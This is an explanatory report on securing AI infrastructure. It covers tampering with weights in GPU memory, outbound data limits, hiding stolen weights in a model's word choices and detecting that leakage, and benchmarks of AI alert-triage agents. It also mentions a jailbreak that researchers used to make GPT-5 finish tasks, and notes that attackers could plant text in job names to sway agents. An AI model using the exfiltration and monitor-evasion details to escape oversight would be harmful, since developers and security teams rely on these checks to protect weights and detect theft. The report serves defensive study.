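A hash can show that a file of weights is intact in storage. To run the model, a server copies those weights into the memory of its graphics processors (GPUs), where someone may be able to change them without changing the file. In October 2026, Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* described a demonstration of this problem, carried out with the chip company NVIDIA. Eclypsium sells security for hardware and firmware, the built-in software that controls a machine's components.

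The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, reports that researchers remotely altered weights to make a model give a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan, and to make a model advise a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Such an attack takes less than a minute, and users would not notice it. Two independent hardware specialists endorsed the findings. NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of these scenarios and that strong memory protection blocks them.

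*Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) identifies the host, the ordinary computer that controls the GPUs, as the easiest way in. An intruder there has to log in and run programs, so normal telemetry may reveal the attack. Attacks through firmware are harder to detect. Many servers have a management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff restart and repair the machine remotely. NVIDIA's security team found 18 vulnerabilities in a firmware package common on these controllers.

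An attacker may not need to start with control of the host. heise online's *GPUBreach* describes an attack in which a program running on a GPU disturbs the GPU's memory until some bits flip. Researchers had already used such flips to damage a model's weights. In the newer attack, the program gains access to all of that memory and then, through flaws in NVIDIA's drivers, full control of the host.

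A developer could regularly hash the weights in GPU memory, but if the intruder controls the host, its software might return the original file's hash. The developer could also monitor what runs on the GPU. In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) used a malicious Python module to rewrite a model's weights in GPU memory. Their company, Stealthium, sells a sensor that links each GPU operation to the code that requested it, and the sensor detected the change in their laboratory test. A security operations centre could collect this telemetry, but to use it, the centre would first have to learn which operations are normal for each model.

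Hardware can also prove its own condition. In September 2026 the company OPAQUE published the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that locks weights to approved hardware. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) points out that the standard's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips.

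## Watching for stolen weights and hijacked computing power, from 2024

Signed checkpoints can show whether someone has changed a model's weights, but they can't reveal theft, because copying a file doesn't change its hash. To detect copying, a security operations centre has to watch who reads the weights and how much data leaves the network. It also has to watch the processors, because some intruders want free computing power rather than the model.

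### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, is the best-known guide to protecting weights. It draws on interviews with more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It lists 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels (SLs) by the strongest attacker that each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the controls |
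|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A log of which accounts accessed the weights, and when |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Logs that nobody can edit; searches for stray copies of the weights |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people; anomaly detection; decoy files |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Outbound limits and log protection built into hardware |
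| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for all weights not serving customers |

The levels are based on expert judgement, not tests. The experts mostly agreed on SL1 and SL2, but some thought the SL3 controls would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would stop the strongest states. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt at detailed requirements for it.

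### Few ways to reach the weights

Most researchers can do their work without reading the weights, by sending inputs to the model and receiving its outputs through an interface that security staff have checked. For the rest, RAND's SL3 allows about 100 people to run their own code near the weights with limited output, 50 to work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. Some experts wanted to cut the total to the low tens, and others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

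These restrictions make monitoring much easier. If only 20 people can copy the weights, copies are rare enough for someone to check each one, so the base-rate problem largely disappears.

Anthropic announced stricter protections for its weights in May 2025, with more than 100 security controls. As at OpenAI, access to the weights needs a second person's approval and expires automatically. Employees must also use a physical security key and give a reason for access. An intruder with one stolen account can't get in alone, though two colluding employees still could.

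A decoy can produce a very clear alert. The centre places a fake weights file on a poorly protected server that no employee has any reason to use, and investigates whenever someone opens it. Anthropic's full report on its 2025 protections lists decoys among the company's monitoring tools. RAND includes them in SL3 but notes that many experts think they don't work. An insider who knows where the real weights are can ignore the fake ones, but a decoy costs little and should raise few false alarms.

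### The arithmetic of an outbound limit

Weights are much larger than most things worth stealing, so a limit on outbound traffic can make them slow to copy. Copying takes M / R seconds, where M is the size of the weights in bits and R is the outbound rate in bits per second. A terabyte of weights (8 trillion bits) takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours, at 100 megabits a second, and about 93 days at 1 megabit a second.

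The extra time gives the security team more chances to notice the theft. If the team has a 1% chance of discovering it on any given day, an intruder who needs 22 hours will escape notice 99% of the time, but one who needs 93 days will do so only 39% of the time. The limit has to cover total traffic, because thousands of servers could each send a small part of the weights without any one of them sending an unusual amount of data.

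Anthropic described its own limits on outbound data as "preliminary" and did not publish the rate. It expects eventually to set them low enough that even an intruder with deep access to its systems would struggle to remove the weights before someone noticed. Setting the limits also forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect other problems.

An intruder can save time by compressing the weights before copying them out. Companies compress models up to fourfold to run them more cheaply, but an intruder can compress them much further and restore lost performance with extra training. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 16-fold to 100-fold compression is possible with little loss.

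| Outbound limit | 1 TB, uncompressed | Compressed 16-fold | Compressed 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 83 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 14 hours | 2 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 6 days | 22 hours |
| 5% of the weights a year | 20 years | 15 months | 73 days |

The evidence for such compression comes from small models. The researchers reduced a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, which is closer to 14-fold than 16-fold, then trained it on a billion tokens to repair the damage. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. A model with 7 billion parameters fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits, although it had only a twentieth as much repair training. The 100-fold figure is based on how closely a larger model's compressed weights matched the originals,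 and the researchers did not fully test whether that model still worked. RAND advises assuming that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than the file, which looks sensible given these results.

Compression also weakens one of RAND's examples. For SL3, RAND suggests that approved researchers could each take out 1 gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts at most. One researcher would need 83 years to remove a terabyte at that rate. An intruder who controlled all 50 accounts and compressed the terabyte 16-fold could remove it in less than six weeks.

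RAND's suggested limit for SL4, in the last row of the table, would be very hard to combine with a public chatbot. It allows 50 gigabytes of output a year for a terabyte of weights. If each customer receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes, 50 gigabytes is enough for fewer than 4,600 customers.

Compressing the answers would let the same outbound limit serve more customers. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, had a model shorten its answers and then compressed them to about 3% of their original size. At that ratio, the limit would serve roughly 150,000 customers, still far too few for a popular service. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether outbound limits were practical. The limits are easier to apply to a research cluster, which has no customers waiting for answers.

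A hidden mark can help investigators trace stolen weights. Brown and colleagues embedded a code for the time and place in one layer of a model, and the code survived further training. They did not test whether a thief could remove it deliberately.

Limits on outbound data cannot protect research ideas. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a person can pass on some of them in a brief conversation.

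### Weights hidden in a model's answers

A server that answers customers has to send out text, so an intruder who controls it can hide data in the answers. Suppose the model is about equally likely to continue a sentence with "big" or "large". The server chooses "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1, and an accomplice posing as a customer decodes the text. The answer reads normally, so a filter that looks for strange text is unlikely to catch it.

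Brown and colleagues estimated how long such a theft would take for a model with 1.8 trillion parameters. They assumed that the attacker had 200,000 customer accounts, each receiving ten pages a day, and could use a tenth of the output for hidden data. Under those assumptions, the theft would take 6,000 days, or 188 days with 32-fold compression. If each account also received one image a day, stealing the compressed weights would take less than four days.

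Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, proposed checking whether the model would really have chosen the words that the server sent. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the server then picks one at random. The randomness comes from a number called a seed. In one common method, the server uses the seed to generate a random number g(i) for each token i, then picks the token with the highest value of:

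score(i) / T + g(i)

Here T is the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the text is. A trusted server with the same model, text and seed can repeat the choice. It processes the whole logged answer in one pass, which takes less computing than generating it again. It can also check only a random sample of answers, as long as the intruder can't predict which ones.

Uncompromised servers sometimes fail this check too. Processors round numbers, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different total, and when two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one is chosen. The checker must therefore accept more than one token at some positions. If it accepts A tokens at a position, an intruder can hide at most log₂(A) bits there, which is zero when A is 1 and one bit when A is 2. Adding these limits across all positions gives an upper limit on the total leak, however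 the intruder encodes the data.

For a model with 30 billion parameters, the maximum leak was under 0.5% of what an unchecked server could leak. The researchers estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model from a server that sends a terabyte of traffic a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. This assumes that the logs and the checking server are trustworthy, and that the intruder has no other way to send data, such as varying the time between answers.

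The 2025 method grades individual tokens, but each company must decide when to raise an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested a simple rule that raises an alarm at the first token graded "dangerous". The rule missed the attack on all four models when the intruder did not know the seed. It also raised a false alarm in every series of 250 honest answers.

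Their own method combines weak evidence from many answers. The software first measures how often honest answers contain a suspicious mismatch, meaning one where the leading tokens were not close to a tie. Let q be a cautious upper estimate of that rate. The evidence starts at 1, and after each answer the software multiplies it by:

1 + λ(A − q)

Now A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. λ sets how strongly the software reacts. If q is 5% and λ is 10, a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 10.5 and a clean answer halves it. Even if honest answers contain mismatches at the full 5% rate, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 10.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 1, so the evidence does not grow on average.

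The software raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 200. An honest server has at most a 1 in 200 chance of reaching that threshold, however long the monitoring lasts, because of Ville's inequality. Allowing for error in the estimate of q raises the maximum risk of a false alarm to 1%. The full system averages seven versions of this calculation, each with a different definition of a close tie. Its guarantee holds only while the model, the serving software and the mix of prompts stay the same.

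The method caught the intruder who lacked the seed after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model, and raised no false alarms. An intruder who knows the seed can use only near-ties, where honest servers also produce mismatches. On one model, the system never caught this intruder within 250 answers, even at the highest rate tested, about 0.03 bits per token.

At that rate, an attacker with 200,000 accounts, each receiving ten pages a day, would need about 34 years to extract a one-terabyte model compressed 16-fold. But extracting a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens each. The check therefore protects weights much better than it protects small secrets stored on the same server.

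### Hijacked clusters and stolen keys

Someone who steals computing power has to keep the processors running, which leaves a continuing record. In a training cluster, the centre can compare the scheduler's records with the load on each processor. Suppose the scheduler has assigned 700 of 1,000 processors, but 740 are busy. The extra 40 may be running leftovers from crashed jobs or work that someone started without the scheduler.

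The pattern of activity helps to distinguish cryptocurrency mining from training. Mining typically keeps processors steadily busy, reads very little data and maintains a small connection to an outside address. Training reads far more data, moves large volumes between machines and regularly saves checkpoints. Brown and colleagues note that the normal load on machines that serve customers varies a lot, which makes misuse harder to spot there.

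Signs that someone has hijacked a company's rented cloud machines include new machines in a region the company has never used, requests for higher usage limits and a sudden rise in spending. Stolen model-access keys leave similar signs. For example, a key always used from one office may start to be used from several countries, at all hours, for models its owner has never used. A thief may first test the key with a deliberately invalid request, because the error message can show whether the key works without running up a charge.

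Thieves can also spread their requests over many accounts. RAND therefore recommends looking for unusual activity across all users combined, as well as in each account. The same check may reveal someone collecting answers to train a rival model.

Spending alerts are simple but can be slow. If a thief with a stolen key spends $1,000 an hour, a daily check may come after $24,000 has gone, while an hourly check limits the loss to about $1,000. A successful product launch can look like theft on the bill, so someone still has to ask the key's owner. Keys can leak from any software that handles them, as happened with LiteLLM in March 2026.

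In March 2024 the security company Oligo exposed a campaign in which attackers had been breaking into clusters that used Ray, an open-source program for spreading AI work across machines. The campaign had run for about seven months, though some owners may have noticed sooner. The attackers mined cryptocurrency and stole passwords and access keys. Ray let anyone who could reach it submit a job because its developer expected customers to keep it on a private network, but some had left it open to the internet. An intruder's work could therefore look like an ordinary Ray job, and comparing processor load with scheduled jobs might not have revealed it. The owners also needed to check who had submitted each job and which outside addresses it contacted.

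### What developers had achieved by 2026

Anthropic designed its 2025 protections, called ASL-3, to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and "basic" insiders, and explicitly excluded state attackers and sophisticated insiders. It also said it was still reducing the number of exceptions to its controls. Despite the similar name, ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard and does not certify that the company meets RAND's SL3.

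In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told the US Congress that access controls and continuous monitoring are among the foundations of AI security. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but did not say in the testimony what level of security any of them had reached.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, places the leading companies broadly at SL3, but it cites no audit, so this is one outside observer's judgement. The essay also criticises several lapses at Anthropic. In April 2026, for example, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach the company's Mythos Preview model on the day its restricted release began. Reaching a model is much less serious than copying its weights, but the incident suggests that controls on outside partners were weaker than those on the weights.

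According to the essay, Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 shows some progress towards SL4, including limits on outbound data. However, Anthropic enforces these limits through the network, whereas SL4 requires hardware to enforce them. An intruder who takes over the network's controls might be able to raise such a limit, but could not make a low-capacity cable carry more data.

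## AI agents that investigate alerts, 2023 to 2026

Storage logs, outbound limits and processor checks produce alerts that someone has to investigate. Since 2023, language models have done part of this work.

The first products, such as Microsoft's Security Copilot, announced in March 2023, were mainly assistants. Analysts could ask them to summarise an alert, explain a strange command or draft a search, but still ran the investigation themselves. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou) cites a study of more than 3,000 questions that analysts asked language models over ten months. The analysts mostly wanted explanations, scripts and summaries rather than decisions about alerts.

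AI triage agents run their own searches when investigating an alert. Many use a method called ReAct, short for "reason and act", which researchers presented in 2023. The model writes down what it needs to find out, calls a tool such as a log search, reads the result and decides what to do next. It repeats these steps until it gives a verdict or reaches a limit on the number of tool calls.

### One agent at work

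*Experiences of Using Agentic AI* describes an agent that two researchers built for a university's security operations centre, where they worked as entry-level analysts. The agent runs an open-weight model on the centre's own machines because the logs are not allowed to leave the network.

In November 2025 the centre received an alert about a machine that had contacted an outside address, in traffic that matched the signature of a known backdoor program. The agent investigated as follows:

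1. It searched the network logs for traffic between the two addresses.
2. It looked up the destination on VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of many security scanners. Of 95 scanners, 17 flagged the domain, though none flagged the numerical address.
3. It searched a second set of logs for the internal address of the machine involved.
4. It checked which device had been using that internal address at the time.
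5. It found the device's owner in the organisation's directory.
6. It reported that the machine was probably compromised, attached the evidence, and recommended isolating the machine and blocking the destination.

At this centre, a person reviews every report. In a more automated centre, the verdict alone would determine whether the alert was closed or sent to a tier 2 analyst. Under the instructions printed with the paper, a person runs some of the internal searches and pastes in the results, so the agent may have had more help than the list suggests.

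The agent misjudged another ticket, an alert about a possible attack on a database through a web server. It called the alert malicious based on the signature and VirusTotal. The analyst then told it to examine the traffic, which showed a request for an ordinary picture. The picture's file name contained "Reverse(1)", which had triggered the rule. The agent changed its verdict to a likely false positive.

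The researchers presented a field test at a workshop of the NDSS security conference in February 2026. They timed themselves on eight real tickets, handling each once by hand and once with the agent. The total was 105 minutes by hand and 68 with the agent. Because a ticket is easier the second time, they alternated which method came first. On first attempts alone, the four tickets they handled by hand averaged 16 minutes, and the four they handled with the agent averaged 10. The saving is useful, but eight tickets are very few, the testers had built the tool, and they reported no error rate.

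### Five designs tested on the same alerts

Tsegai and colleagues measured error rates in October 2026 with a test called ALERT-BENCH. They replayed four days of logs from a simulated company network, including a multi-stage attack, through a working SIEM. The agent starts with only one alert. It can search for related alerts, look up an address or user name, count events and look for unusual patterns. It must then dismiss or escalate the alert.

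Of the 1,247 alerts in the sample, 225 came from the attack. The researchers ran five common agent designs on every alert. All five used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The false escalation counts below are calculated from the paper's published scores.

| Design | How it reaches a verdict | Attack alerts missed, of 225 | Benign alerts escalated, of 1,022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then answers | 91 (40.4%) | 1 |
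| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own answer | 115 (51.1%) | 65 |
| ReAct | Chooses each search after reading the last result | 116 (51.6%) | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) | 3 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, writes itself checking questions, then revises | 158 (70.2%) | 69 |

Direct-Prompt, the simplest design, did best. Chain-of-Verification used more than six times as many tokens per alert and missed 67 more attack alerts.

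The five designs also missed different alerts. Escalating every alert that at least one of them escalated would have caught 199 of the 225, but it would also have sent analysts 143 benign alerts.

### Why the agents dismissed real attacks

The agents often treated an empty search as a sign that no attack had happened, but a search can also come back empty because the agent looked at the wrong hour or the wrong machine. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records at all, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something.

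Alerts with no related records may be harder, so this comparison doesn't prove that the empty results caused the dismissals. Comparing two designs, ReAct and Direct-Prompt, makes that explanation more plausible. On the 120 attack alerts where both found records, they performed similarly, with ReAct escalating 79 and Direct-Prompt 85. But ReAct found no records much more often than Direct-Prompt did. Its escalation rate for attack alerts fell from 86.5% when no search came back empty to 11.9% after two empty searches.

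Across the five designs, the agent had found at least some records in 391 of the 602 wrong dismissals, so empty searches can't explain all of these errors.

Self-review was the second problem. Chain-of-Verification changed its verdict on 157 alerts, correcting 25 mistakes but making 132 correct verdicts wrong. Self-Refine corrected 16 mistakes and made 79 correct verdicts wrong. In most of Self-Refine's reversals, the agent had found no new records and was only reinterpreting those it already had. After review, Self-Refine escalated dozens of harmless alerts, while Chain-of-Verification dropped many correct escalations.

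Third, the agents did not investigate more thoroughly before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. A careful investigator would, because a dismissed alert may never get a second look. All five designs made about as many searches before dismissing as before escalating, and four had found fewer records before dismissing. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before dismissing and 1.24 before escalating.

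### A separate challenger and judge

Tsegai and colleagues designed an agent system called AIDA to fix these problems. It splits the work among three roles, each played by a language model:

- The Strategist searches for evidence and commits to a proposed verdict, citing the records that support it.
- The Adversary sees the verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for claims that the records contradict and for missing evidence.
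- The Judge weighs both sides and either decides or orders another round of searches.

Ordinary software runs the searches and keeps a log that no role can overwrite. The log shows whether a search found nothing or failed. The Judge can dismiss an alert only if there is evidence of a harmless explanation or the investigation was thorough enough to justify dismissal.

In one case, the alert reported a successful login to a mail server. The Strategist found seven logins to the same account within three minutes and concluded, with 95% confidence, that an attacker was running a script. The Adversary pointed out that all seven came from one internal address, that none had failed, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

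AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) in the set of 1,247. It escalated 230 alerts (18.4% of the set), including 12 benign ones. It made about twice as many searches before a dismissal as before an escalation, and it had found some records each time it dismissed an attack alert. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly preventing the escalation of a benign alert. Without the Judge, there would have been 43 false escalations instead of 12.

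The Adversary and the Judge probably explain less of the improvement than one would expect from the design. In a follow-up test on 300 of the alerts, the Strategist alone and the full system each caught 50 of 54 attack alerts. The full system made one false escalation instead of five, but it used more than five times as many tokens. The Adversary's contribution was too small to distinguish from chance. Extra rounds didn't help either, because with GPT-4.1 the Judge never requested one.

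Much of the gain therefore seems to come from the Strategist's instructions and the way it receives evidence. According to the instructions, an alert may be the only trace of scanning, and a lack of related events doesn't make the scanning harmless. This advice is good but fits the dataset very closely. The researchers also adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same attack.

The choice of model mattered at least as much. Qwen3.5 9B, a small open-weight model, matched GPT-4.1's score on the 300 alerts. With the same design, the similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B caught only 5 of the 54 attack alerts.

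### What the 3.1% figure is worth

In the test, 18% of alerts came from an attack. Most centres would see a far smaller share, so precision there would be much lower under Axelsson's base-rate formula. AIDA wrongly escalated 12 of 1,022 benign alerts, a false-positive rate of 1.2%. The table applies that rate, and Direct-Prompt's, to lower base rates.

| Share of alerts that are hostile | AIDA's precision | Direct-Prompt's precision |
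|---|---|---|
| 18% (the test) | 95% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 45% | 86% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 38% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% | 6% |

If a centre received 10,000 alerts a day, ten of them hostile, AIDA would escalate about 127, including nearly all of the hostile ones. Checking these at 15 minutes each would take 32 hours, or four eight-hour shifts. That is still much better than having 10,000 alerts that nobody has time to read. Direct-Prompt would escalate only about 16 but would dismiss four of the ten hostile alerts. Direct-Prompt's figures are rough because they rest on a single false escalation.

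AIDA costs about 11 cents per alert with GPT-4.1. Running it on every alert at the supercomputing centre in Illinois would cost between $2,600 and $14,600 a day. A centre would probably use cheap filters first and send only the remaining alerts to an agent.

The recall figure has a weaker basis than the sample size suggests. Two rules about rejected requests to a web server produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, as the attacker scanned for hidden pages and weak software. Neither rule fired on a benign event in the sample. A filter that escalated every alert from those two rules and dismissed everything else would have caught 220 attack alerts with no false escalations, slightly better than AIDA, which caught 218 with 12 false escalations. Nobody could have known this in advance, and on many websites a broken link would trigger the same rules. But because such a crude filter could outperform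 AIDA on this test, the result is weak evidence of how an agent would handle a subtle intrusion.

Only five attack alerts came from anything other than web scanning, and AIDA missed four of them. Three of the four were for a scan for running services, and the fourth was for an intruder gaining administrator rights, which is much more serious. Three of AIDA's seven misses matched a benign log entry in everything except the time and process number, so the alert alone was not enough to tell whether it was an attack.

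All 225 alerts also belonged to the same attack, so a system could miss some of them and still detect the attack. Direct-Prompt escalated 86 of the 126 alerts from one of the scans, more than enough for an analyst to notice it. The most important alerts come from steps that leave only one or two traces, and the sample has too few of these to measure performance on them.

The researchers also ran a smaller test with a different attack, which included password cracking and data theft. Only 20 of the 337 alerts (6%) were hostile. AIDA caught 19 of them and escalated two benign alerts. The result is encouraging, but the logs come from the same family of recorded datasets as the first test's, and 20 hostile alerts are too few for a precise estimate.

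### Finding evidence and reading it

Agents do better in other tests when they don't have to find the evidence. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, March 2026) introduced SIABench, whose triage part has 135 network alerts, 55 real and 80 false. Each alert comes with a packet capture, a recording of the relevant traffic, cut to about 10,000 packets.

GPT-5 caught 52 of the 55 real alerts and wrongly flagged none of the 80 false ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 54 but flagged seven false ones, and the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini flagged 34 false ones. GPT-5 is also a stronger model than GPT-4.1, so the contrast with ALERT-BENCH doesn't isolate the effect of supplying the evidence. Eighty false alerts are too few to establish a very low false-positive rate, because a model with a true rate of 3% would classify all 80 correctly about one time in 11.

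The other part of SIABench has 25 full investigations with 229 questions in total, such as which address carried out a scan and what the attacker ran next. The agent has to analyse network recordings, memory dumps or malicious files. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered about 82% of the questions correctly but got everything right in only 8 of the 25 investigations, and GPT-5 did so in 5. Many failures followed from an earlier one. For example, an agent that could not extract a malicious document from the traffic then got every question about the document wrong.

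Models had improved quickly from GPT-4o, a 2024 model that had answered 58% of the questions. By December 2026 the tested models were well behind the best available, so current agents may do considerably better. Restrictions on models can also be an obstacle. GPT-5 stopped on some tasks with policy-violation errors, and the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's restrictions, to make it finish. A security team cannot rely on a jailbreak during an incident.

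*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) tested how much a fixed workflow helps a model that starts with almost no information. The researchers, from the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, invented an alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour". Their system first runs a standard query that summarises the logs. A model then picks up to four more queries from a list, may write one of its own, and chooses keywords to search for in the text logs. In a second call, the model summarises the results. In a third, it either gives a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain, or sends the case through one more round.

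The researchers ran four models 100 times each on logs from an attack. With only the alert and the first summary, the models never answered "malicious". About two-thirds of their verdicts were "uncertain" and the rest "benign". With the full workflow, they answered "malicious" in 81% to 100% of runs. One search found 286 failed logins for a single user, which the first summary did not show.

On logs from a quiet period, only 2 of 400 runs ended in a false "malicious" verdict, but GPT-5-mini returned a verdict of "uncertain" in all of its runs. An agent that always does this won't dismiss a real attack, but it saves no work because a person still has to check each harmless alert.

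These percentages measure consistency more than accuracy, because each model analysed the same two sets of logs 100 times. The instructions also included looking for repeated login failures and scanning, which made up most of the attack. The comparison system could not search the logs, so the study shows that letting a model search them helps, but not that this workflow is better than another.

### Alerts from working companies

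Recorded attacks on test networks lack the local habits that make real alerts difficult to investigate. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) used several thousand investigations from companies' own security operations centres. Several of the researchers work for Fluency Security, which sells monitoring software. In CORTEX, one agent classifies each alert, for example as an unusual login or a new administrator account. Specialised agents then gather evidence using a set procedure for that type of alert, and a final agent writes the verdict. The system escalates the alert if any specialised agent recommends escalation.

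CORTEX had an F1 score of 0.78 for alerts that needed action, compared with 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools. Its reported false-positive rate was 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for the single agent. CORTEX used nearly six times as many tokens and took two and a half minutes per alert instead of 45 seconds. The paper doesn't give the share of real attacks that CORTEX missed or clearly define its false-positive rate, so neither measure can safely be compared with ALERT-BENCH results.

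Local habits also change, so *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) tested whether an agent tuned on one period's alerts still works in the next. The study used four kinds of alert from a large company and treated the decisions of the company's own analysts as the right answers. For each kind, a model wrote a set of triage instructions and revised them repeatedly using 100 past alerts. The system accepted only instructions that missed none of the real threats among those 100.

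On 150 later alerts of each kind, the agent using these instructions still caught every threat for three of the four kinds. For two of those three, it was so cautious that it could close only about a third of the harmless alerts of one kind and about half of the other. For the fourth kind, which concerned programs running on the company's machines, it missed about 12 of 60 threats. It had missed none during tuning, and without tuning the model would have missed about 14. Judging these alerts requires knowing which program started which and what is normal for that machine. The same is true of an alert about a data-processing worker reading a file of credentials.

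Chen and colleagues suggest having people check a sample of the alerts that the agent closes, and retuning when they find a missed threat. A small sample will rarely include one. If one closed alert in 10,000 is a missed threat, a team that checks 100 a day will find one about every 100 days.

### A vendor-backed trial with 148 professionals

Most centres use these tools alongside people, so how well people perform with them also matters. The largest trial compared professionals working with and without a product from Dropzone AI, which sells AI triage agents. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports that people using the product finished investigations 45% to 61% faster and were 22% to 29% more accurate. The Alliance is an industry association, and Dropzone, a member, supported the project. According to IT Brief, the Alliance's analysts interpreted the data, and the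 Alliance says that Dropzone did not influence the findings.

The organisers randomly assigned the trial's 148 participants to use either the product or ordinary tools. Random assignment is a strength that most studies of such products lack. Each participant investigated two simulated alerts, one about unauthorised access to cloud storage and one about failed logins.

The claimed accuracy gain of 22% to 29% is doubtful. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives accuracy of 97% with the product and 86% without it on the first alert, and 85% and 81% on the second. Those gains are much smaller than claimed, whether measured in percentage points or relative to accuracy without the product. If the figures are shares of participants, the second gap is about three people, which could easily be chance.

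The time savings are larger and more believable. The product also seemed to help as people tired: the completeness of their work fell by 16% from the first alert to the second, compared with 29% for people without the product. But the trial covered alerts in which a person had to confirm a malicious finding, so it can't show whether people would notice when the product wrongly dismissed an attack.

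### Agents inside AI companies

None of these studies used telemetry from a training cluster. The closest account is by Anthropic (2026), an AI developer, which describes its own system, CLUE ("Claude Looks Up Evidence"). CLUE investigates each alert before a person sees it and assigns a verdict and a confidence score. It can search Anthropic's security logs, internal documents, code and staff messages. If an alert reports a strange configuration change, for example, CLUE can check whether the team responsible had discussed planned maintenance.

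Anthropic reports that about one in three alerts were false positives before CLUE, and that the share has since fallen to 7%. That is far lower than the base-rate calculation would suggest for AIDA. How false positives are defined may explain part of the gap, because CLUE has a separate "expected behavior" verdict that might cover many alerts other studies count as false positives.

Anthropic also estimates that CLUE did 1,870 hours of work in 30 days. People would not otherwise have done all of it, since many low-confidence alerts previously went unexamined. The company says accuracy is harder to measure than speed. It gives no figure for missed attacks and doesn't mention alerts from training clusters. Hugging Face also used AI triage during the July 2026 intrusion.

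Some findings from office networks probably apply even more strongly to training clusters. Logs from short-lived containers and overloaded machines can be incomplete, so a search may come back empty because records are missing. An agent that treats an empty search as reassuring would then dismiss alerts from the machines it has the least information about. AIDA records when a search fails, but a search that runs correctly over incomplete logs looks the same as one that runs over complete logs and finds nothing. To tell them apart, the agent needs a tool that reports whether the machine was sending logs at the time.

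The agent would also need to know why a job is running. Tsegai and colleagues suggest giving agents access to account roles, approved maintenance and change records. In a training cluster, the most useful addition would probably be the scheduler's job records. Instructions tuned on last month's experiments may go out of date faster than they did at the company in the *REFINE* study. Attackers may plant text in job names or datasets to influence the agent, a risk that Eilertsen and colleagues mention but did not test.

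An AI developer could build its own version of ALERT-BENCH from its cluster's logs. Its staff could stage thefts and unauthorised changes, mix the resulting alerts with ordinary ones, and count the agent's mistakes. The attacks should vary enough that no simple filter can catch them all. To be reasonably sure that the agent's false-positive rate is below 0.1%, the developer would need to test it on about 3,000 benign alerts, nearly three times as many as ALERT-BENCH had, and see no false escalations.

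## The LiteLLM and Mercor breaches of March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets a program use AI models from many companies through one interface. It needs a key for each company's service, so a machine that runs it may hold keys to all the models its owner uses. On 24 March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP published two versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords and keys. One victim was Mercor, which supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

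### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* traces the attack to Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security that checks software for known weaknesses. In late February an attacker exploited a badly configured workflow in Trivy's public code repository and stole an access token. Aqua began replacing its credentials on 1 March but did not replace them all at once, which left some access open. On 19 March TeamPCP used that access to publish malicious versions of Trivy.

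LiteLLM ran Trivy as part of its build process. In *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief name three weaknesses: the build system did not pin Trivy to a specific version, it stored permanent credentials for publishing LiteLLM, and it ran all the build steps in one shared environment. The poisoned version of Trivy could therefore read the publishing credentials.

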